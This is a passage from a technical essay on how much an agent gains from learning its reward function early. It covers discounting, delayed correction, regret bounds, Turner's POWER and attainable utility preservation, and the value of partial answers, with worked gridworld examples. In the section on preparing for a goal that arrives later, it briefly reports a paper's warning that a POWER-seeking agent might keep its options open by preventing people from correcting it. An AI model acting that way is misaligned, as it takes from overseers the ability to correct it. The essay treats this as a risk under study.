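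Suppose instead that the agent thinks it equally likely that the right branch pays nothing. Without an answer, it always goes left, because the right branch is never worth more than 6.25 on average. Learning the reward function is worth 0 at γ = 0.2, 1.25 at γ = 0.5, and 0 at γ = 0.8.

In the other example, the right branch leads to a delayed jackpot worth 200γ⁴, and the left branch again pays 10. If the jackpot has a 50% chance of being there, the value of finding out is zero until γ reaches about 0.47, where an informed agent starts going for a jackpot it knows is there. The value then rises to 5 at γ = 0.56, where the uninformed agent starts going right as well. It stays at 5 for higher γ, even though the jackpot is worth more, because both agents now collect the jackpot whenever it is there. Knowing whether the jackpot is there only saves the informed agent from giving up 10 for nothing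 in the half of cases where it isn't.

If the best policy for each likely reward function is the same at every γ between 0 and 1, then a value of zero at one such γ means a value of zero at all of them. This is because the value is zero exactly when almost all the reward functions share an optimal policy. According to Turner, the best policy in a deterministic environment can change with γ only if the agent can face a choice between a smaller reward now and a larger one later. Even when the agent can face such a choice, some reward functions have the same best policy at every γ. For example, if only one square in a deterministic maze gives a reward, the best policy is to take the shortest path to it at any discount rate.

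### Trading patience for different rewards

It might seem that we could avoid the discount rate by absorbing it into the rewards. Turner's Proposition D.35 shows how to do this for one reward function at a time. Start with a reward function R and its optimal values V* at discount rate γ. To move to another rate γ′, give each state the reward

R′(s) = V*(s) − γ′ × max_a E[V*(next state)].

At the rate γ′, R′ has the same optimal policies and optimal values as R had at γ, but the value of reward information can change. Under R_A at γ = 0.9, the start state is worth 9, room A 10 and room B 0. Moving to γ′ = 0.5 gives the start state a reward of 9 − 5 = 4, room A a reward of 10 − 5 = 5, and room B a reward of 0. The best policy is still to go to room A, and it still earns 9. The same change to R_B gives the start state a reward of 4 and room B a reward of 5.

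Under the mean of these two new reward functions, the start state gives 4 and each room gives 2.5. An uninformed robot earns 4 + 2.5 = 6.5, so the answer is worth 2.5, down from 4.5 before the change. The new rewards preserve what the best policy earns but not what the others earn, and choosing the wrong room now reduces the robot's total by 5 instead of 9. Optimal policies and values show whether an answer is worth anything, but not how much, because they don't show how badly the agent would do without it.

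The proposition also helps interpret a result about inferring a reward function from an expert's actions. *On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Doshi-Velez and Hsu, 2023) finds that when data is scarce, assuming a shorter horizon than the expert's often works better. The paper's explanation is that the number of policies that could be optimal grows with the discount factor γ, which makes overfitting easier. If that number always grew with γ, a patient agent would have more policies to choose between, and perhaps more use for an answer about the reward function.

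By Turner's proposition, any policy that is optimal for some state-based reward function at one discount rate is also optimal for another such function at any other rate. So without restrictions on the rewards, the number of policies that are optimal for some reward function doesn't grow with γ. Xu and colleagues require each state to have one action with a strictly higher immediate reward than the rest. Under this restriction, the number can grow only if that action is the same under every reward function. Otherwise, any policy is optimal at every γ for the function that gives a reward of 1 for following it and 0 for anything else. For a particular prior, the number can also fall as γ rises. In the prize example, each reward function has its own best choice below γ = 0.4, and above it they share one.

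### When nobody has chosen the discount rate for its own sake

So far γ has described what the agent cares about, but designers often set it for other reasons. Grand-Clément and Petrik note that in some applications it only serves to make an algorithm converge or to reduce noise in its estimates. Samiei and colleagues trained agents to collect 40 rewards scattered around a grid and judged them mainly by the undiscounted total. The best effective horizon was about 16 steps when the rewards lay close together and about 32 steps when they were more spread out. In a task with a large prize that disappeared after a time limit, the best horizon was 128 steps.

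A discount rate that helps an agent learn can give a very misleading value for reward information. If a designer uses γ = 0.9 for convenience but cares about roughly the next hundred steps, the robot in front of the 20-move corridor will value an answer at 0.55 when it is worth about 40.

One remedy is to look for conclusions that hold at every discount rate γ close enough to 1. A policy is Blackwell-optimal if it is optimal for all such γ. Grand-Clément and Petrik prove that every finite Markov decision process has a threshold below 1, the Blackwell discount factor, above which all optimal policies are Blackwell-optimal. If the prior contains finitely many reward functions, we can find the threshold for each function and for their mean, and take the highest. Above it, the informed and uninformed agents can keep the same policies as γ rises, so the value of reward information follows a single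 formula.

A continuous prior may have no such threshold. In a version of one of Turner's examples, a nearby room gives a reward of x per step, and a room one step further away gives 1 per step. The nearby room is better when x is greater than γ, which is possible for every γ below 1. If x is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, the total value of learning it is γ(1−γ)/2 for γ of at least 0.5. This falls from 0.125 at γ = 0.5 to 0.045 at γ = 0.9 and 0.005 at γ = 0.99. Even the total goes to zero as the agent becomes more patient, because the agent will almost always walk the extra step.

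*Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning* (2021) warns that setting γ as close to 1 as a computer allows may fail to separate policies that have the same long-run reward but differ in finer respects, because numerical precision is limited. For rooms that merge after one step, the answer's whole value comes from such a difference, so rounding could erase it.

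## When the reward function will be learned later anyway

Turner's definition compares an agent that knows the reward function from the start with one that never learns it. Many agents fall between the two, because someone will correct them later or because they can observe the rewards they receive. They will get part of the value of reward information anyway, so telling them the reward function early adds only the rest of that value.

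Write V_now for the informed agent's average, E[V*(R)], and V_never for the uninformed agent's, V*(R̄). Let V_late be the most an agent can expect if it will hear the answer later or can learn by acting. Then

V_never ≤ V_late ≤ V_now.

The left inequality holds because an agent can ignore whatever it learns later. The right one holds because, under each reward function R, nothing the late learner does can earn more than V*(R). The value of reward information therefore splits into two parts:

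V_now − V_never = (V_late − V_never) + (V_now − V_late).

The value of learning later is V_late − V_never, and the value of an early answer is V_now − V_late. An agent deciding whether to stop and ask should base its decision on the value of an early answer, which can be tiny even when the value of reward information is large.

*Knowledge is Reward* (Ambrogioni, 2021) uses a similar ordering for agents that learn by acting, but with a lower baseline. Its baseline agent has stopped learning, draws one candidate reward function at random from its beliefs, and follows the best policy for it. In the two-room world with p = 0.9 and γ = 0.9, such a robot picks the right room with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82 and earns 7.38 on average. Planning for the mean reward function earns 8.1. Full knowledge therefore adds 1.62 by Ambrogioni's measure and 0.9 by Turner's.

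### An answer at step 5

Suppose R_A and R_B are equally likely, and at step 5 someone will tell the robot which is right, in time for its next move. Suppose also that the robot can wait in the start state, where it earns nothing. How much reward it loses by not knowing from the start depends on what it can do before then.

If the robot can cross from one room to the other in a single move, it should pick a room immediately. It earns 0.5 per step on average for steps 1 to 5, and 1 per step from step 6 on:

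0.5 × (0.9 + 0.81 + … + 0.9⁵) + 0.9⁶/0.1 = 1.84 + 5.31 = 7.16.

If the rooms are permanent, the robot can wait at the start and enter the right one at step 6, which earns 5.31. Going straight into a room earns 4.5, and the robot then learns the answer too late to use it.

| Robot's situation | Return at γ = 0.9 | Value of an early answer | Return at γ = 0.99 | Value of an early answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
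| Knows from the start | 9 | – | 99 | – |
| Can swap rooms in one move | 7.16 | 1.84 | 96.57 | 2.43 |
| Waits outside permanent rooms | 5.31 | 3.69 | 94.15 | 4.85 |
| Must enter a permanent room at once | 4.5 | 4.5 | 49.5 | 49.5 |

As γ approaches 1, the value of an early answer approaches 2.5 for the robot that can swap rooms and 5 for the one that can wait. For a robot that has to commit, the value grows without limit.

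Waiting t steps outside permanent rooms is better than guessing when γ^t is greater than the robot's confidence in its best guess. With even odds, waiting is worthwhile for up to 6 steps at γ = 0.9 and up to 68 at γ = 0.99. A robot that is 90% sure of R_A should wait at most 10 steps at γ = 0.99.

### Preparing for a goal that will arrive later

*Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* treats the general case as a game between a human, who knows the reward function, and an assistant, which has only a prior over it. The human reveals the whole reward function at a random step t. The timing doesn't depend on the assistant's actions, and the assistant learns nothing about the reward function before then. Afterwards it follows an optimal policy, so only its behavior before t is left to choose.

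The paper gives the example of an Uber driver without a passenger. The driver doesn't yet know the goal, which is the next customer's route, and so should go somewhere convenient for many probable customers.

Theorem 2.7 of the paper shows what the assistant should maximise. Before the disclosure, it earns whatever the mean reward function gives in the states it visits. At the disclosure it is in some state s_t, from which an informed agent earns E[V*(R)] on average. By the definition of POWER, that is R̄(s_t) + γ/(1−γ) × POWER(s_t). Discounting everything back to the start and multiplying by 1−γ gives

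normalised value = (1−γ) E[R̄(s₀) + γR̄(s₁) + … + γ^t R̄(s_t)] + E[γ^(t+1) POWER(s_t)].

The assistant trades average reward now against its ability to pursue many possible goals later. In the two-room world, waiting at the start earns no average reward but keeps POWER at 1, so the formula gives 0.9⁶ = 0.531 per step, or 5.31 in total. Entering a permanent room earns 0.5 per step on average but halves POWER, for a total of 4.5.

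Only POWER matters if the mean reward is the same in every state. If POWER is the same in every state, the assistant can follow the mean reward function until it learns more about the true one. The paper warns that, in the first case, an agent that shares its environment with people may keep its POWER high by preventing them from correcting it. The model rules this out by assuming that the human's message always gets through.

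Planning around an unknown disclosure date would be hard in general, but it becomes an ordinary planning problem if the disclosure has the same chance q of coming at every step. To see why, let W(s) be the expected value on arriving in state s, just before the assistant finds out whether this is the step. With probability q it hears the answer and expects E[V*(R)] from s. Otherwise it collects R̄(s) and moves on. So

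W(s) = q E[V*(R)] + (1−q) R̄(s) + (1−q)γ × max_a E[W(next state)].

This is the usual equation for optimal value, with the discount rate lowered to (1−q)γ and a new reward function

R′(s) = (1−q) R̄(s) + q E[V*(R) from s].

This is the paper's Theorem 2.9. In the two-room world with q = 0.2 and γ = 0.9, the start state's true reward is 0, but its reward under R′ is 0.2 × 9 = 1.8. A permanent room's is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 5 = 1.4, so the robot should wait. The average return is 5.79 for waiting and 4.5 for guessing. The two are equal at q = 1/9. Below that, guessing is better because the robot is too unlikely to learn the reward function soon.

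The same theorem gives a rule for how cautious an agent should be. Dividing R′ by 1−q leaves the mean reward plus q/(1−q) times the average optimal value, so the weight on keeping options open equals the odds that the reward function is disclosed at each step. These odds go to zero as the chance of disclosure does, so the later an agent expects to be corrected, the less weight it should put on keeping its options open. Turner mistakenly writes in the thesis that the odds go to infinity, and so concludes that the agent becomes more conservative the later it expects correction.

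### Two tests in gridworlds

The paper tests this way of scoring behaviour in two small grids. In both, the agent gets a reward of 1 for each step it spends on a goal square. In Options, an agent that takes the direct route pushes a crate into a corner, and nobody can get it out. In Damage, a person paces across the agent's path, and the agent can bump into them.

One agent, called Vanilla, follows the best policy for the goal square alone. The other uses attainable utility preservation (AUP), a method of Turner's that penalizes actions that change how well the agent could pursue 20 randomly drawn reward functions, compared with doing nothing. After ten steps, each agent learns a new reward function. Its score is the return it has earned by then under that function, plus the optimal value from the state it has reached, discounted at a rate of 0.996.

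The new reward function came from one of three sources. The first was a set of 1,000 random reward functions, with each state's reward drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The second was the intended reward function, which gives 1 at the goal square and −2 for the side effect. The third was its negative.

| AUP's score minus Vanilla's | Options | Damage |
|---|---|---|
| Random rewards: share of draws where AUP did better | 78% | 49% |
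| Random rewards: mean difference | 15.59 | 1.22 |
| Random rewards: median difference | 10.27 | −0.03 |
| Intended goal | 472 | 495 |
| Negative of the intended goal | −2 | −20 |

Both agents start in the same place, so they would earn the same score if they knew the reward function from the start. Any difference in their actual scores is therefore a difference in how much they would gain from being told it at once. On average over the random rewards in Options, being told at once is worth 15.59 less to the AUP agent than to Vanilla. This is modest, since rewards between 0 and 1 can add up to 250 at this discount rate. In Damage the difference is close to zero, and the paper says its authors don't know why the two grids differ.

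The results for the intended goal are much larger because an unending penalty of 2 per step adds up to 500. But AUP was built to avoid these side effects, as the paper acknowledges, so the score of −2 or −20 on the reversed goal is more informative. It shows that the AUP agent gave up very little even if the side effect turned out to be desirable.

A variant described in an appendix makes it harder to tell which part of the method is responsible. It drops the absolute value from the penalty, so the agent is penalized for gaining the ability to pursue the random goals and rewarded for losing it. By the theorem, this looks like the wrong incentive for an agent about to learn its goal, yet the variant produced the same behaviour before the disclosure and so got the same scores. These two grids are evidence that the score identifies behaviour people would call careful, but they are poor evidence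 that preserving POWER makes an agent careful.

### Mistakes the agent can undo

Learning the reward function late is nearly as good as learning it early if the agent can return to its start state. Turner's Proposition F.246 bounds the loss from the delay. Suppose the agent follows any policy for t steps, then learns the reward function, and can always return to its start state in k more steps. Its proportional regret is at most 1 − γ^(t+k), whatever the reward function is.

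For the proof, let n = t + k and imagine a slower agent that walks back to the start before doing anything useful. If the round trip earns G in discounted reward, the slower agent earns G + γ^n V*(R) in total. The real agent does at least as well, so its regret is at most

(1−γ^n) V*(R) − G.

Next we need the gap between the best and worst values. Repeating the same round trip forever earns G + γ^n G + γ^(2n) G + …, which is G/(1−γ^n). The worst policy earns no more than this, so the gap is at least

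V*(R) − G/(1−γ^n) = ((1−γ^n) V*(R) − G) / (1−γ^n).

Dividing the bound on regret by the bound on the gap leaves 1 − γ^n.

With t = k = 5, the bound is 0.65 at γ = 0.9, 0.096 at γ = 0.99 and 0.01 at γ = 0.999. This bound can't be improved in general. In one of Turner's examples, the start state gives a reward of 0, a detour gives 0.5 and the best state gives 1. An agent that takes the detour for one step and needs one more to get back has a proportional regret of exactly 1 − γ².

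The first half of the proof also limits the value of an early answer, in units of reward. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, then V*(R) is at most 1/(1−γ) and G is at least 0, so the regret is at most (1−γ^n)/(1−γ), which is never more than n. Averaging over the prior gives

value of an early answer ≤ t + k.

If an agent will learn the reward function in five steps anyway, and can then undo everything it did in five more, it should never give up more than 10 units of reward to learn it now, even if the value of reward information is in the thousands.

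In a communicating environment, the agent can reach every state from every other. Turner proves (Proposition F.248) that proportional regret is then zero at γ = 1, because only the long-run average reward matters and the best achievable average is the same from every state. Turner also conjectures (F.249) that proportional regret can be made as small as we like at some γ below 1, for any policy the agent follows before its correction.

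For deterministic environments this follows directly from Proposition F.246. With |S| states, the shortest way back takes at most |S| − 1 steps, so proportional regret is at most 1 − γ^(t+|S|−1). This is below ε whenever

γ > (1−ε)^(1/(t+|S|−1)).

With ten states, a correction at step 5 and ε = 0.05, any γ above about 0.9964 will do.

The argument extends to stochastic environments. Let N be the step, now random, at which the agent first returns to the start after its correction. The slower agent earns G + E[γ^N] V*(R), and repeating the trip forever earns G/(1 − E[γ^N]), so the same division bounds proportional regret by 1 − E[γ^N]. By Jensen's inequality, E[γ^N] is at least γ^E[N]. In a finite communicating environment, the agent can return from every state in finite expected time, so the bound goes to zero as γ approaches 1, which proves the conjecture in full. For example, if the robot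 hears the answer at step 5 and the door back jams nine times in ten, E[N] is 15 and proportional regret is at most 0.14 at γ = 0.99.

### Steps the agent can't take back

The bound does not help if the agent must make a permanent choice before it receives any correction. In Turner's example, the first step forces the agent into one of two branches, and the possible reward functions disagree about which is better. Every deterministic policy then has the maximum worst-case proportional regret, however soon the correction comes. Turner remarks that one branch still seems to destroy fewer options than the other. Worst-case regret does not reflect this difference, and Turner gives this as a reason to stop judging correctable agents by their worst case.

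Averages do register the difference. Suppose there are ten permanent rooms, exactly one of which pays 1 per step, and each is equally likely to be the one. Going left takes the robot straight into the first room. Going right takes it into a hall with doors to the other nine. Neither move is reversible, and the robot will hear which room pays after its first step. At γ = 0.9:

- Going left earns 0.1 × 9 = 0.9 on average.
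- Going right and then entering the right room, if it is there, earns 0.9 × 8.1 = 7.29.
- A robot that knows from the start earns 0.1 × 9 + 0.9 × 8.1 = 8.19.

A robot that will never hear the answer should go left, because every room looks equally good and the first one is a step closer. The value of reward information is therefore 8.19 − 0.9 = 7.29. Learning the answer later would still provide 6.39 of this, so learning it early adds only 0.9. The robot gets the 6.39 only if it plans ahead for learning the answer. If it plans for the mean reward function until it hears the answer, it goes left and loses nearly all the value.

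Economists know this problem from decisions about land. In 1974 Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, showed that someone who replaces uncertain future benefits with their averages will be too ready to build on a site that can't be restored. The correction is now called quasi-option value, the extra amount a preserved site is worth because its owner will know more later. The hall is the preserved site in our example. It is worth 0.81 to a robot that will have to guess among the nine rooms and 7.29 to one that will know which is right, so its quasi-option value is 6.48.

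### Finding out by trying

So far the agent has learned the reward function from someone else, but if it can see each reward as it collects it, it can also learn by trying things. Suppose the two rooms of the original example are connected and R_A and R_B are equally likely. The robot enters room A and, if it gets no reward there, moves to room B. At γ = 0.9 its return is 9 half the time and 8.1 the other half, or 8.55 on average. Knowing the reward function at the start would raise this to 9, a gain of 0.45, which is a tenth of the value of reward information. If the robot can't leave the room it chooses, seeing the reward there doesn't help, and knowing the reward function at the start is worth the full 4.5.

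The search takes longer with more rooms. Suppose only one of ten rooms gives reward, and the robot can step from any room to any other. At γ = 0.99, it earns 94.7 on average by trying the rooms in turn, compared with 99 if it knew which room to go to and 9.9 if it had to guess one room and stay there.

Trying things often has a cost, and the agent has to plan for what it might learn. The standard method adds the agent's beliefs to the description of the state. If b is its current probability distribution over reward functions, then the value of being in state s with beliefs b is

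W(s, b) = (average reward in s under b) + γ × max_a E[W(s′, b′)],

where s′ is the next state and b′ is what the beliefs become, by Bayes' rule, after the agent sees what happens. In principle this solves the problem exactly. In practice the number of possible beliefs grows so fast that only small cases are feasible.

For example, suppose a robot can move between two rooms. Room A has a 0.3 probability of always giving a reward of 1, and otherwise never gives any. Room C always gives 0.6. If the robot can't learn, it should go to C, for an expected total of 5.4. If it can learn, it can try A first and move to C when A gives nothing, which raises the total to 0.3 × 9 + 0.7 × 4.86 = 6.10. A robot that knows A's reward from the start expects 6.48. The value of reward information is therefore 1.08, and the robot gets 0.70 of that by trying A. A robot that can learn should start with A if the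 probability that A gives a reward is at least 13%, compared with 60% for a robot that can't.

Dearden, Friedman and Andre (1999), in *Model based Bayesian Exploration*, offer a shortcut based on Howard's theory of information value. The agent averages each action's optimal value over the possibilities, then calculates the expected gain from learning that action's true value. Learning the true value of the action with the highest average helps only if that value is lower than the second-highest average. Learning the true value of any other action helps only if it is higher than the highest average. The agent adds each action's expected gain to its average and picks the action with the highest total.

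In the example, the averages are 6.10 for going to A and 6.37 for going to C. Adding the expected gains, 0.79 for A and 0.49 for C, gives totals of 6.89 and 6.86, so the robot correctly chooses A.

Dearden and colleagues describe the expected gain as an upper bound on the value of looking one step ahead, and looking no further can be a serious flaw. In the example with permanent rooms, suppose R_A and R_B are equally likely and the robot can wait at the start, though nobody will ever tell it which is correct. Under either reward function, the best plan after one step of waiting earns 8.1, so waiting has an average of 8.1 and no expected gain. Entering room A has an average of 4.5 and an expected gain of 0.45. Under the rule, the robot waits now and at every later step, so it never earns anything. This happens because the averages assume that the robot will know the reward function after its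 next move, which is false here.

### Many fresh starts

Regret is the total an agent loses while it learns, so an upper bound on regret is also an upper bound on the value of an early answer. The best bounds are for an agent that acts over many episodes, each with a fixed length and the same starting point.

Goo and Hong (2026), in *Minimax-Optimality of Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning*, study a simple method. Before each episode the agent draws one candidate at random from its current beliefs, follows the best policy for that candidate until the episode ends, and updates its beliefs on what it saw. With S states, A actions and K episodes of H steps, they prove that its expected total loss, compared with full knowledge from the start, is of order

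√(S A H³ K),

leaving out logarithmic factors and a term that barely grows with K. Earlier analyses with sharp bounds needed a prior that treats different parts of the problem as independent. Goo and Hong's bound holds for any prior, which matters here because the robot's beliefs about its rooms are linked. If room A pays, room B doesn't.

An agent that never learns the reward function can lose the same amount in every episode, so the value of reward information can grow in proportion to the number of episodes, K. If the agent will learn the reward function anyway, the value of learning it early grows at most in proportion to √K, so its value per episode approaches zero as K grows. This bound is loose when K is small. With three states, two actions and ten steps per episode, the bound is about 7.7 per episode after 100 episodes, when the maximum reward per episode is 10, and about 0.08 after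 a million episodes.

The robot in the two-room world does much better than this. Suppose it can't leave a room during an episode, but each new ten-step episode puts it back at the start, where it can choose again. Its first guess is wrong half the time, and a wrong guess loses it nine steps of reward. After that it knows which room gives reward. With no discounting, an early answer is therefore worth 4.5 steps of reward on average over the robot's whole life, whether it has ten episodes or a million. A robot that never learned would lose that much on average in every episode.

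Bounds of this kind are averages over the prior. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* makes this point about an earlier result for the same method and notes that the method may still learn slowly in particular hard cases.

Random draws are also limited because, as Ambrogioni observes, an agent using them only takes actions that are best under some candidate reward function. For example, a notice board in a side room might show whether room A or room B has the reward. The best policy under R_A goes straight to A, and the best policy under R_B goes straight to B, so the agent never reads the board. An agent that plans over its beliefs can read the board first if the detour is worth the time.

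### When experience shows no reward

None of this applies if the agent can't see its rewards. It may observe every consequence of its actions and still not know what they were worth, as when a cleaning robot sees that it has thrown away a pile of papers but not whether anyone wanted them. Its beliefs about the reward function then don't change, so planning over beliefs reduces to planning for the mean reward function. V_late equals V_never, and an answer is worth the full value of reward information to the agent. The assistant in the delayed specification game is in this position until the human speaks.

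Seeing rewards doesn't always help either. If all the likely reward functions assign the same rewards to the places the agent visits, the agent can't tell the functions apart from its experience there. An agent that settles for a compromise, like room C in the earlier examples, may never learn where it could get more reward.

### Goals that change

An answer can also go out of date. Suppose that exactly one of the two rooms pays at any time, and that before each step there is a chance σ, below 1/2, that the reward moves to the other room. If the robot hears at step 0 which room is the right one, the probability that it is still right m steps later is

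1/2 + (1−2σ)^m / 2.

A robot with no information is right half the time, so at step m the answer gains (1−2σ)^m / 2. Discounting and adding up from step 1 gives

value of the answer = γ′ / (2(1−γ′)), where γ′ = γ(1−2σ).

Without drift, the answer is worth 4.5 at γ = 0.9, as before. With a 10% chance of a switch per step, γ′ is 0.72 and the answer is worth 1.29. Drift has the same effect here as a lower discount factor. Even for patient agents, with γ close to 1, the answer is worth at most 2 at this switch rate.

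Shaiderman and Solan (2026), in *Value of Information in Dynamic Decision Making*, study how much it helps to keep checking on something that changes. One of their examples is a navy that looks for a submarine in one sector a day and has to say where it is on a given date. In the model, a hidden state moves at random among k possibilities. At each stage the decision maker names one of them and hears only whether it was right. The payoff, between 0 and 1, depends on the last guess alone. If v_n is the best expected payoff when the nth guess is the one that counts, and v_∞ is its limit as n grows, they prove that

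0 ≤ v_∞ − v_n ≤ (1 − 1/k)^(n−1).

With ten possibilities, 44 checks are enough to get within 0.01 of the limit, so there is little point in starting earlier than that.

If we read the hidden state as a user's changing goal, the theorem covers one final decision after a series of yes-or-no questions, but not rewards earned along the way. It also assumes that the goal starts from a distribution that the drift leaves unchanged. The bound limits what additional checks can add. It isn't the rate at which an old answer loses its value, since it applies even to a goal that never changes, where an old answer keeps its value.

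Sometimes additional checks stop helping. In one of Shaiderman and Solan's four-state examples, the chance of a correct final guess is 0.489 after one check and 0.500 after two, and more checks don't raise it further.

From other starting points, a later deadline can even lower the payoff. In their example with two states, the first guess is right with probability 2/3. With one check and one more step of drift, the probability falls to 0.611, and it keeps falling towards 0.6 as the number of checks grows. The checks themselves do no harm, but each one postpones the decision, and the starting beliefs, which were unusually informative, are worth less by then. If the drift can eventually lead from any state to any other and doesn't run in a fixed cycle, the payoff converges to the same limit from any starting beliefs, at a geometric rate that depends on the drift.

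## What a partial or unreliable answer is worth

In the cases so far, the agent was either told the full, correct reward function or inferred it from the rewards it received. People usually tell it less. A user might only compare two options or say what they would do in one situation, and they might be wrong. The value of a query is how much the agent can expect to gain from getting such an answer before it acts.

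### From answers to policies

Suppose the agent expects answer j to its question with probability P(j). After hearing j, it updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule, and the mean reward function changes from R̄ to R̄_j. If it will learn nothing more, it should then plan for R̄_j, so

value of a query = Σ_j P(j) V*(R̄_j) − V*(R̄).

*Maximizing Expected Value of Information in Decision Problems* (Cohn, 2016) uses this formula to choose questions for a human user. The formula leaves out the cost of asking, so the agent has to compare that cost with the result.

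The value of a query lies between zero and the value of reward information. It can't be negative because the updated means average back to R̄ and optimal value is convex. For the upper limit, V*(R̄_j) is at most E[V*(R) | j], the average return of an agent that hears j and then the full reward function. Averaging over the answers gives E[V*(R)]. Subtracting one value from the other shows exactly what the query leaves behind:

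value of reward information = value of the query + average value of reward information after the answer.

So if learning the whole reward function is worth little, no question about it can be worth much.

A single answer can still lower the reward the robot expects, even when it leads to a better choice. Suppose the robot in the two-room world gives R_A a probability of 0.7, and γ = 0.9, so it expects 6.3 from going to room A. An adviser who is right 80% of the time then says "B". The probability of R_B rises to 0.63, and the robot now expects only 5.7 from its best choice, going to room B. *Selecting Operator Queries using Expected Myopic Gain*, by Cohn, Maxim and colleagues, avoids counting this as a loss by judging the old and new policies under the same updated beliefs. Going to A would now earn 3.3 on average, so the robot gains about 2.4 by switching to B.

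### Answers too weak to change the plan

Let the adviser be right with probability q, whichever reward function is correct. If the answer is "A", the robot goes to A as it would have done anyway, provided q is at least 0.3. If the answer is "B", it has two possibilities to weigh:

- R_B is right and the adviser said so, with probability 0.3q.
- R_A is right and the adviser made a mistake, with probability 0.7(1−q).

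Switching to B pays only if 0.3q is greater than 0.7(1−q), which means q > 0.7. The robot then follows the adviser every time and is right with probability q, so

value of the query = (q − 0.7) · γ/(1−γ) for q > 0.7, and 0 for q between 0.3 and 0.7.

At γ = 0.9, an adviser who is right 80% of the time is worth 0.9, and one who is always right is worth 2.7. An adviser who is right 70% of the time is worth nothing, because the robot is already that sure by itself. (One who is right less than 30% of the time is useful again, since the robot can do the opposite.)

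*Payoffs-Beliefs Duality and the Value of Information* (De Lara and Gossner, 2019) generalizes this threshold. Its confidence set contains every belief under which all the agent's currently optimal choices stay optimal. Information has no value exactly when every answer leaves the agent's beliefs inside this set. Otherwise, its value is at most a constant times the average distance from the updated belief to the set.

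A good compromise makes the confidence set wider. If we add room C, which gives 0.6 under both reward functions, the robot goes there whenever p is between 0.4 and 0.6. When the robot starts at p = 0.5, an adviser who is right with probability q is useful only if q is above 0.6, and is then worth 9(q − 0.6). Without room C, the robot is undecided between A and B at p = 0.5, so any adviser who is right more than half the time is worth something.

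The size of the confidence set is unrelated to how much the agent could learn. When the agent is unsure only about the scale of the rewards, an answer can remove all its doubt and still be worthless.

### The first little bit of information

*A Nonconcavity in the Value of Information* (Radner and Stiglitz, 1984) presents a well-known result about weak information. *Another Look at the Radner-Stiglitz Nonconcavity in the Value of Information* (Chade and Schlee, 2001) restates and extends it. Let θ measure the amount of information, such as the hours a firm spends on market research, with θ = 0 meaning none. Under certain conditions, the value of information has zero slope at θ = 0.

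The original theorem assumes finitely many messages and states of the world. It also assumes that the probability of each message changes smoothly as θ rises from zero, and that some optimal choice changes continuously with θ and is the same choice a₀ after every message when θ = 0.

The reason is short. Write μ(s) for the prior probability of state s, u(a₀, s) for the payoff of a₀ in that state, and P(y | s) for the chance of message y. When θ rises slightly from zero, the small change in the agent's choices has no first-order effect, because those choices were already optimal. Only the change in the messages matters, and the slope is

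Σ_s μ(s) u(a₀, s) × Σ_y (rate of change of P(y | s)).

The message probabilities always add up to 1, so their rates of change add up to zero, and so does the whole expression.

If information is valuable at all, its value must therefore rise more than proportionally with its amount over some range. A buyer who pays a fixed price per unit will buy either none or a substantial amount. The robot at p = 0.7 is an extreme case, because the value of the adviser's answer stays at zero as q rises from 0.5 to 0.7 and then rises at a constant rate.

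One exception is that an agent indifferent between two options gains from even the first hint. In one of Chade and Schlee's examples, every action is equally good beforehand, and the value of information rises in a straight line from zero. Without room C, the robot at p = 0.5 is also indifferent.

The other exception is information that is rare but decisive. Suppose an adviser replies only one time in ten but is always right. At p = 0.7, this adviser is worth 0.1 × 2.7 = 0.27, while one who always replies and is right 70% of the time is worth nothing. The theorem's conditions fail because a reply, however unlikely, changes the robot's beliefs completely.

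In De Lara and Gossner's insurance example, the value of news depends on the customer's initial estimate of their risk. The customer will learn that their risk of a loss is higher or lower than they thought by a small amount ε. If their initial estimate is well below a threshold of about 0.33, they don't buy insurance either way, so the news is worthless. At the threshold, its value is proportional to ε. Above the threshold, the customer adjusts their cover slightly, and the value is proportional to ε², which is much smaller than ε.

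A robot with a finite set of policies can't make small adjustments like this. Either its current best policy is still best after a small change in beliefs, or the robot is indifferent between policies that differ in value under some reward functions. A question whose answer is only weakly informative is useful only in the second case.

Later authors disagree about how general the result is. *A tight sufficient condition for Radner-Stiglitz nonconcavity in the value of information* shows that if the average change in beliefs shrinks to zero faster than θ does, the first small amount of information has zero marginal value for every agent, whatever its preferences. De Lara and Gossner show that this condition easily fails. If an agent watches a noisy continuous signal for a short time θ, its beliefs move by about √θ on average, which is much more than θ. For an undecided agent, the first moment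 of watching then has infinite marginal value.

Chade and Schlee prove that relabelling the amount of information leaves the buyer with the same choices if the costs are relabelled in the same way. But Whitmeyer (2024), in *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information*, finds that one natural measure of the amount of information makes its value concave everywhere, while another almost never does. A claim that returns to information increase or diminish is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which kind of information is increasing.

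### A limit from information theory

The amount an agent learns from an answer does put a ceiling on what the answer is worth. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the updated beliefs equal the old ones and grows as they move apart. Its average over the possible answers is called the information gain. Wei (2024), in *Value of Information and Reward Specification in Active Inference and POMDPs*, proves a bound for one observation of a hidden state. Treating the reward function as that hidden state gives

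value of a query ≤ R_max/(1−γ) × √(2 × information gain),

where R_max is the largest absolute reward and the gain is in natural units (one bit is 0.693 of these).

The table applies this to the two-room world at p = 0.7 and γ = 0.9.

| Answer | Information gain (bits) | True value | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right 60% of the time | 0.02 | 0 | 1.84 |
| Right 70% of the time | 0.10 | 0 | 3.73 |
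| Right 80% of the time | 0.24 | 0.9 | 5.72 |
| Always right | 0.88 | 2.7 | 11.05 |
| Always right, but comes one time in ten | 0.09 | 0.27 | 3.50 |

The bound for a perfect answer is higher than 9, the most the robot can earn. The ranking can also be wrong, since only the rare answer has any value, even though it conveys slightly less information than the answer that is right 70% of the time.

The bound loses accuracy because its derivation does not account for whether the agent would change its policy, or whether the reward functions it is learning about disagree on anything that matters. One way to derive it starts from the fact that when beliefs move by some total amount, the value of any policy changes by at most that amount times R_max/(1−γ). The square root comes from Pinsker's inequality, which limits how far beliefs can move for a given KL divergence.

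The bound is much tighter when the robot is undecided. At p = 0.5 with two rooms, an adviser who is right with probability 0.5 + ε is worth 9ε, and for small ε the bound is about 20ε. So it can't be improved by much without using more facts about the agent's situation. But the bound can prove that an answer is worth little only when the information gain is very small. To guarantee a value below 0.1 at γ = 0.9, the gain has to be below 0.00005 nats.

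### Questions that are useful only together

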